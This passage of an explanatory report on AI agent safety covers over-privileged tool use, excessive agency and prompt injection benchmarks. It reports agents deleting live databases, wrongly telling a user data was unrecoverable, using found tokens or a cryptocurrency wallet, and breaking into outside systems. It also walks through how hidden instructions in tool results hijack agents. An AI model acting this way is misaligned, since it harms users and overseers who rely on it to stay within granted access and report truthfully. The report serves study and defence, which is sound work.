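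Developers who use an open model also have to test the host, because the same model can behave differently at different hosting companies. Each host decides how far to compress the model, how to present the schemas to it and how to extract tool calls from its text. The last two choices can affect results a great deal, as the small Qwen model's BFCL scores with two different adapters showed. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes a checker that sends the same requests to different hosts and compares how often each one returns a tool call and how often the arguments fit the schema.

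Compression may also have affected the home-automation results. Kasnesis and colleagues used Gemma models that Google had trained to tolerate compression and Qwen models compressed only after training, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap between the two families came from this difference.

### Holding back doubtful calls

A test suite estimates how often an agent makes mistakes, but it can't identify which calls are wrong once the agent is in use. To help catch those errors, developers could measure how uncertain the model was when it wrote each call and send the most uncertain ones to a person. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to measure this uncertainty on single-turn requests from BFCL.

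A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. The method that generally worked best adds up the uncertainty of all the tokens in a call:

$$u = -\sum_{i} \log p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of token i. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9, another 0.8 and all the others 1, then u is about 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72 for the whole call.

Ye and colleagues judged such a score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over eight models, the simple sum reached 0.76 on a mix of answerable requests. Counting only the tokens that involve a real choice, such as a function name or a value, raised this to 0.78, but the difference was not statistically significant.

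Semantic entropy, a method that needs more compute, has the model write ten more versions of the call, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the groups are. It reached 0.72, or 0.74 when using AST matching to group the versions. The method does well on ordinary questions, but function calls leave a model less room to vary. The average token probability was 0.97 for function calls and 0.71 for general-knowledge questions.

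In one example, a model added an unwanted argument, `year=1882`, to a call about a Rodin sculpture. The further versions of the call all repeated the mistake and differed only in details such as the type of quotation mark. But the token `year` had a noticeably lower probability than most other tokens, so the simple sum could detect the mistake.

Holding back the least certain 30% of requests raised accuracy on the rest from 79% to 86% for the hardest type, which requires several calls and a choice among several functions. Out of 100 such requests, the model would normally get 21 wrong. With 30 held back, the system would execute 70 and get about 10 wrong, so the 30 would include about 11 mistakes and 19 requests the model got right. For simple requests, accuracy rose from just under 92% to 96%, so a reviewer would look at about 25 correct calls to catch 5 wrong ones. The gain was larger,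 roughly 10 points, when the test included requests that none of the functions could serve.

These results come from models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Providers of the strongest models often don't disclose token probabilities. Without them, developers can't compute the simple sum, but they can still use methods that only compare several outputs. Ye and colleagues also didn't test multi-turn conversations, where an early mistake can make later calls wrong even if the model's confidence in them is high.

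Reviewing 30% of calls would be far too many for the shop's order lookups but might be acceptable for large refunds. The shop could apply the check only to `issue_refund` and set the threshold using traces from its own test suite, where it already knows which calls were wrong.

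## What damage can an agent do when nobody attacks it?

A test suite roughly estimates how often the shop's agent writes a wrong call, but the damage from a wrong call depends mostly on what the tools can reach. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 refunds a month and gets the amount wrong in 20 of them (1%). If the shop's code rejects any refund above the order total, each mistake costs at most the price of one order. But if the agent can also delete records from the order database, one wrong call a year might do more damage than all the bad refunds together, while barely changing the agent's score in any test.

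A chatbot without tools can make the same mistakes, but they usually do less harm. If it wrongly writes "I have deleted your order history", the customer is misinformed, but her order history is still there. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

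### Excessive agency

Security specialists use the term "excessive agency" for systems that let a model do more than its task requires. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, counts it among the main risks of applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction, so the definition covers mistakes as well as attacks. OWASP names three root causes, and the refund agent could easily have all of them.

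Excessive functionality means the agent can call functions it doesn't need. The shop might have taken `get_order` from a third-party package that also contains `delete_order`, or forgotten to disconnect a `create_voucher` tool after trying it out. An extreme case, which OWASP also mentions, is a shell tool in an application that only has to write output to a file.

A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses can do more than the tool needs. `get_order` only needs to read records, but it may log in to the database with an account that can also change and delete them. The account may also be able to read every customer's orders, so a customer who mistypes her order number could see a stranger's address.

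Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead without an independent check. In the shop, an example would be a €1,850 refund that neither a person nor a rule in the code has approved.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) says this edition draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. Prompt injection still ranks first, although it would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone.

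### Access that nobody meant to give

An agent can also have powers that appear in no schema. Ambient authority is access that a program inherits from its surroundings, such as passwords stored on its machine or a connection to the company's internal network. The refund agent's model is never given the payment credentials, but suppose the developer adds a shell tool so that the agent can produce receipts as PDFs. If the shell runs on the shop's server under the same user account as the shop's software, the model's commands can read the payment key and the database password, and can reach nearly everything else that software can.

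*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes two less obvious forms. A company assistant may log in to internal services with a company-wide account, so employees can ask it for files they couldn't open themselves. Or an agent may run in a well-isolated container but have permission to start the company's automated build and release process. That process runs outside the container with credentials for the live systems, so the agent indirectly has much more power than its container suggests.

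A typing error is enough to make an agent leak data through `get_order` and `send_email`. Suppose a customer asks for a copy of her receipt but swaps two digits of the order number. `get_order` returns another customer's order, and `send_email` sends her that person's name, address and purchases. Checking either call alone would reveal nothing wrong, because the lookup was valid and the email went to the address she gave. The mistake is in combining them, which sends one customer's order to another. Goel calls this a composition risk.

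### Do agents pick the more powerful tool?

The risk from excess access depends partly on how often agents use it. In a small test, Goel gave GPT-5.1 tasks that needed only its tools for reading and writing files, but the model used the shell in 4 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three ordinary and three with higher privileges, such as administrator rights. Any one of the six can complete the task, which matters because using a more powerful tool would be reasonable if the ordinary ones couldn't do the job. Two language models checked that each tool could complete the task, and then two human annotators reviewed the scenarios.

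An ordinary tool returns a temporary error the first time the agent calls it and works on every later call. The agent gets up to five turns. In one scenario, a user asks it to enroll a student in a biology course. A small Qwen model tried the normal enrollment tool and got an error saying the service was "momentarily unreachable". Instead of retrying, which would have worked, it switched to `admin_force_entry_tool`, which skips the enrollment rules.

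Formally, let U_i be the set of tools that are sufficient for the task and not yet ruled out at step i, and let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t. Choosing tool t_h is over-privileged if

$$\exists\, t_\ell \in U_i \quad \text{with} \quad p(t_\ell) < p(t_h)$$

Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones. The table gives the share of such scenarios overall and for three of the five types of risk. Each overall share is an average of the published rates for all five types, weighted by the number of scenarios in each.

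| Model | Overall | Administrator rights | Skipping a check | Affecting more than asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
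| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |

The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. A test in which every tool worked the first time would have missed about 90% of these over-privileged choices. Developers who test with mock tools should make some of them fail.

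These rates measure a tendency under pressure, and they don't predict how often a deployed agent would misuse its access. Every scenario offered three needlessly powerful tools, and the ordinary tools always failed at first. The standing instructions also allowed the agent to try other tools after a failure, so switching broke no rule. Whoever gave an enrollment assistant a tool for overriding the enrollment rules arguably made the first mistake. But access can't explain why the models' rates ranged from under 3% to 65%, because all 11 had the same tools and instructions.

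Ordinary safety training did little to reduce over-privilege. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. On a separate test of harmful tasks, one model's harm score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the other's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the share of over-privileged scenarios fell only slightly for the first model, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and rose for the second, from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because a request like enrolling a student is harmless, so the agent has no reason to refuse it.

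Telling the agent to prefer tools with minimal privileges, and to retry before escalating, reduced the rate, but the effect weakened after failed calls. Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first showed the models good examples, then rewarded them in simulated tasks. A model earned 1 point for finishing with ordinary tools alone and lost 1 point for using a powerful tool before it had tried every ordinary one. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. The training scenarios differed from the test scenarios but followed the same design, including the temporary error on the first call. It is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real tools, which fail in less regular ways.

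### Deleted databases and files

The best-known accidental deletion happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-company community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which he later recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

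The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent's account could still delete live data, so whether the agent obeyed the freeze depended entirely on what the model wrote next.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, wiping out three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026) recounts the argument over who was to blame. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many commenters blamed him.

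Other reports describe similar losses:

- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the technical cause. A junction is a folder entry that points to another folder, so deleting what seems to be in one place can remove files somewhere else.
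- An unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.
- An agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system until the machine was unusable, a case from 2024 that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses to show how much the choice of tools matters.

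These cases show that such losses are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often they happen. In several of them, the main account comes from the person who lost the data, who may also have granted the access. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security software for AI systems. More importantly, the count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many agents had the same access and did no damage.

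### What developers disclose

Model developers have better records than their customers because they can read the full traces. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests. Another 21 come from Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. OpenAI published three, and two came from companies that METR doesn't name. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

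Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an example of ambient authority. The agent had a task on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, but had no login. It found another user's access token and used that instead of asking for a login.

Of METR's 44 cases, 25 combined overreach with some deception, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. However, no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

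Anthropic's newest models seem to do this less. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes tests in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

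OpenAI began publishing individual cases after an incident in July 2026. In September it added six, which included hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. By mid-October there were 19, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI often discovered them only months later. Three of the four cases from October show how far an agent can go beyond its task when it has access to the internet:

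- An internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, even though the site had at first blocked its request.
- On 26 June a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it to complete its task. OpenAI noticed in September.
- A model that was looking up public data went on to access and change live systems.

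Another case from June became a political issue in Australia. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the government's Medicare statistics portal during a health research task. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The government disclosed the incident in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response. Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also show delays and worries within the government.

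### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's models can hack, two of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, including the answers to that test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI identified as the main driver of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had removed or reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do without them.

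Other developers then reported similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a case of its own. Google's model entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

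These incidents are a poor guide to how ordinary agents behave, because the developers had told the models to hack, and a customer-service agent has no such instruction. They are better evidence that developers give agents access they don't need. Within a few months, several of the best-resourced AI developers left a connection to other companies' systems open during tests that didn't require one. OpenAI has since stopped its models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that activity for misbehavior.

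### Error, disposition or access?

People who study these cases disagree about what to blame. The simplest explanation is that the model made a mistake. This fits the case of the 48,000 files, where the deletion seems to have followed mishandled folder links, and the case of the customer's receipt that goes to the wrong person. If mistakes were the whole explanation, better models would gradually solve the problem.

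Some of OpenAI's cases don't look like mistakes. In the wallet case, the model questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the hospital case, the model repeatedly asked in its reasoning whether the download was ethical, then went ahead anyway. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives a model, but these traces suggest that the model understood its task and was inclined to finish it even when the means were doubtful.

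Training may create such a disposition. According to Axios, OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some were rewarded for it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist quoted by Forlini, similarly says that if the scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, the model is rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect. A grading error that would only distort a score in a benchmark can teach a model to misbehave if it happens during training.

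The type of task also matters. OpenAI's models behaved worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small scale, with most models becoming more likely to use a powerful tool after an ordinary one failed.

The third explanation is that people gave the agents too much access. Crane's critics took this view of PocketOS. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* notes that both companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that let the models go online, along with tasks that were too hard. Many outside experts also questioned the two companies' practices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The explanation is partly right, because the models could not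 have reached those other companies without an internet connection. But it is also convenient for developers, because a configuration error is easier to fix than a model's disposition.

The evidence fits the view that error and disposition largely determine how often an agent writes a harmful call, while access determines how much harm the call does. The drop from 39% to 3.1% between two Claude models suggests that developers can greatly change the frequency of harmful calls. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the live database with a read-only account, however badly the model behaved.

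Wide access is risky even with a better model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose needlessly powerful tools far less often than any other model, but it still did so in about 14 of 544 scenarios. The shop's agent will probably do so much less often in everyday use. But if it makes 100,000 calls a year with an account that can delete the order database, and just one call in a million does delete it, the shop has about a 10% chance of losing the database within the year.

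## How often do instructions hidden in tool results take over an agent?

The deleted databases and leaked receipts described so far were unintended. An attacker who wants the shop's money or customer data can't call the agent's tools, but can often write something the agent will read. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in an email, web page, database field or other content, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent.

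### One stream of text

The model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's messages and every tool result as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Markers in the sequence show where a tool result begins and ends, and models are trained not to follow instructions in the text between them. But nothing in the model enforces this learned behavior.

A strict barrier would also make the agent useless, because it has to read the price in the result to write the correct refund. Sometimes it has to follow instructions in a result, such as when a programmer asks it to install a package by following the package's documentation. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker tries to make it judge wrongly.

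Attackers can deliver instructions through any channel that the agent reads, including shared documents, bug reports, tool descriptions and text in a screenshot. The instructions may be invisible to people or look like ordinary content. Anthropic treats every page that a web-browsing agent visits as a possible source of attack. Attackers also don't need to choose their victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarizes one of those inboxes.

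The user may not notice that an agent has been hijacked, because it can still complete the task, leave the extra action out of its final answer, or give an innocent reason for it. The trace would show the extra call, but few users read traces.

### Borrowed authority

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to save its debugging output. One user named the billing file in that directory, and the compiler used its own authority to overwrite the file, although the user had no right to change it.

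The shop's agent can make the same mistake. Suppose `get_order` also returns the delivery note that the buyer typed at checkout. An attacker orders a cheap mug and writes instructions for the model in the note. Later, an employee asks the agent to go through the day's open orders. If the agent follows the instructions in the note, its calls run with the shop's credentials, and the payment company and the email provider receive valid requests from the shop.

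In 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In the shop example, `get_order` provides the first two and `send_email` provides the third. This kind of theft fails if any one is missing. An agent that can't send anything out may still obey the note, but it can't leak the customer data.

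The trifecta doesn't cover every attack. A note that triggers a false refund needs only untrusted content and a tool that pays out money, so removing `send_email` wouldn't protect the shop from this attack.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, the visitor can type part of a command and change what the database does. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command.

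The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models, unlike databases, don't distinguish commands from data. They only predict the next token from everything before it. The NCSC therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy and warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does. It advises developers to make attacks less likely and to limit the damage when one succeeds.

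The argument is about guarantees, so it can hold even if attacks very rarely succeed. Training could make a model ignore hidden instructions 99.99% of the time without giving it a boundary between commands and data. How safe that makes the agent depends on the number and quality of an attacker's attempts.

### Measuring an attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for measuring how often hidden instructions take over an agent. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, a messaging service, and an office with email and a calendar. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text in something the agent will read. Programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

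Utility without attack is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

Suppose the shop's agent completes 80% of its tasks when nobody interferes. Over 100 attacked runs, it completes 65 correctly and obeys the attacker in 10. In the other 25 it does neither, perhaps because it noticed the attack and stopped. The attack success rate is 10%, and the attacks also lowered utility from 80% to 65%. The three numbers should be reported together because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%.

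When AgentDojo came out, models solved fewer than 66% of its tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes most public injection benchmarks as saturated for Claude models, so developers now rely on harder tests. Anthropic's injection results include attack success rates but not how often the models still complete the user's task during an attack, so they don't show how often the models resist by abandoning that task.

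### One attempt or many

In late 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, attacked Claude Opus 4.5 with very strong prompt injections. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

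Gray Swan has built a newer benchmark with several AI companies and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants in public competitions wrote the attacks, which aim at irreversible harm such as stealing private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making a payment. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked across several models. The benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in the July 2026 version to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks in the September version. The table gives Anthropic's figures, where it reports them, for how often an attacker succeeds within one attempt and within fifteen.

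| Model | July, 1 attempt | July, 15 attempts | September, 1 attempt | September, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – | – |
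| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from another company in September, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison between companies is reasonably fair. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but tested other companies' models as offered by their developers, possibly with extra safeguards. Anthropic also reports only models that the competitors had not attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

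If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The measured rates are lower than this formula predicts:

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier test) | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
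| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The likely reason is that successes cluster in some scenarios, where an attacker soon gets through, while other scenarios resist nearly every attack. For example, Opus 5's results would be consistent with all the successes falling in one of the 28 scenarios. An average success rate of 0.2% would then mean a 5.6% chance per attempt in that scenario. Fifteen attempts there would produce at least one success 58% of the time, which averages to 2.1% across all 28 scenarios.

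The evidence for clustering is thin for Opus 5, though, because its published 0.2% could be rounded from anything between 0.15% and 0.25%. The lower value predicts 2.2% over fifteen attempts, close to the measured 2.0%. Rounding also matters for Fable 5.1. Its published 0.1% predicts 1.5%, but Anthropic also gives the raw counts, five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. That rate predicts 1.0%, which matches the measured rate. The gaps for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5 are far too large for rounding to explain.

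Because of this clustering, a developer can learn little about a particular agent from an average over scenarios. Fable 5.1's attack success rate at fifteen attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used ordinary tools. The shop's refund agent most resembles the ordinary-tools case.

### Attackers who adapt

The Gray Swan benchmark replays attacks that people wrote earlier, mostly against other models, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

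Anthropic tests for this with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. In the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then runs it unchanged against newer models, with 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. For the September tests, Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, with the models' reasoning switched on. Probes are separate software that screens tool results for injected instructions.

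| Model | Older Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Fewer than 1% of single attempts on the fixed benchmark succeeded against Opus 5, compared with more than 90% of the stronger attempts by Shade. Even with probes, Shade succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

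Anthropic fairly calls the stronger test "highly permissive". Shade was scored on the same scenarios it had practiced on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target agent is set up and risks detection with every failed attempt. The 91% is therefore a bad estimate of the danger to an ordinary user, but it does show that the low scores on older attacks depend on the attacks as well as the model.

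Some of these numbers describe a combination of two models rather than the named model alone. When Fable 5.1's safety filters flag a request as possible hacking, they pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. In the test with the stronger Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But because the filters react to suspicious content, they may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, so this result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune. Customers get the combination, which failed more than half the time without probes.

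### Coding, screens and browsers

Results for one model can vary widely between kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through the screen, attacks without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. For browser use, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's later results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.6 an attack success rate of 80.4% without safeguards and 7.4% with them.

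Seven months after Opus 4.6's zero for coding, the stronger Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in every one of its coding scenarios, even though this newer model had done better than its predecessors on almost every earlier injection test. The scenarios were different, so this doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 was weak in February, but it does show that the zero didn't mean coding agents in general were safe.

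Models have become better at resisting hidden instructions when they use a screen. In July, Opus 4.8 failed 7.14% of the time. In September, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 (0.18%) against Opus 5, though the difference between those two models could easily be chance.

The September results also corrected the labels on some earlier runs, which Gray Swan had marked "without thinking" although the models were reasoning before they acted. With reasoning actually off, Opus 5's rate in screen use was 3.57%, compared with the 0.39% published in July. Developers who switch reasoning off to save time or money may lose some protection.

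### Do more capable models resist better?

More capable models sometimes resist injection better than weaker ones from the same company. In the July benchmark, an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. But Sol was hardly better than its predecessor GPT-5.5, at 20.8%, and in many other comparisons the newer or more capable model did worse. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including injection. Sonnet 5, which is smaller and cheaper than Opus 5, resisted both versions of Shade better than Opus 5 did in coding.

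Anthropic reported that, at its release, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external test. But in the browser test Anthropic ran for the Opus 5 release, attacks on Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. So more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to attacks, and resistance in one kind of task doesn't reliably carry over to another.

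Training models to resist hidden instructions probably explains more of the improvement than general capability does. Small models have improved too, which is hard to attribute to capability alone. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a clear improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

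Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. VentureBeat compared what the large developers disclose and found many measures that only Anthropic had published. Buyers should not prefer a developer because it publishes no failure rates, even though one that publishes detailed rates can look worse by comparison.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers have repeatedly shown that injections work on products people use. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email make the assistant leak internal company data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. In January 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, the security firm PromptArmor showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Cowork send a user's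 files to an attacker.

A case from February 2026 went beyond a demonstration. The makers of Cline, a coding tool, used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a report could take over this agent and open a path to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. About a week later, someone used stolen credentials to publish an altered version that installed another program on users' computers. The added program was not malicious, but the attacker could have chosen one that was. The damage was possible because the agent, whose only job was to label bug reports, could run shell commands and shared a build system with the release process.

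Confirmed attacks of this kind still seem to be rare. OWASP's 2026 ranking showed that prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. This could be because attackers have easier methods, or because few agents with dangerous access read untrusted content. Victims could also be missing attacks, because a hijacked agent's calls look like its ordinary ones in most logs. Nobody has published a count of attempts against agents in use, so there is no real-world attack success rate to compare with the benchmark figures.

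### Is the problem nearly solved?

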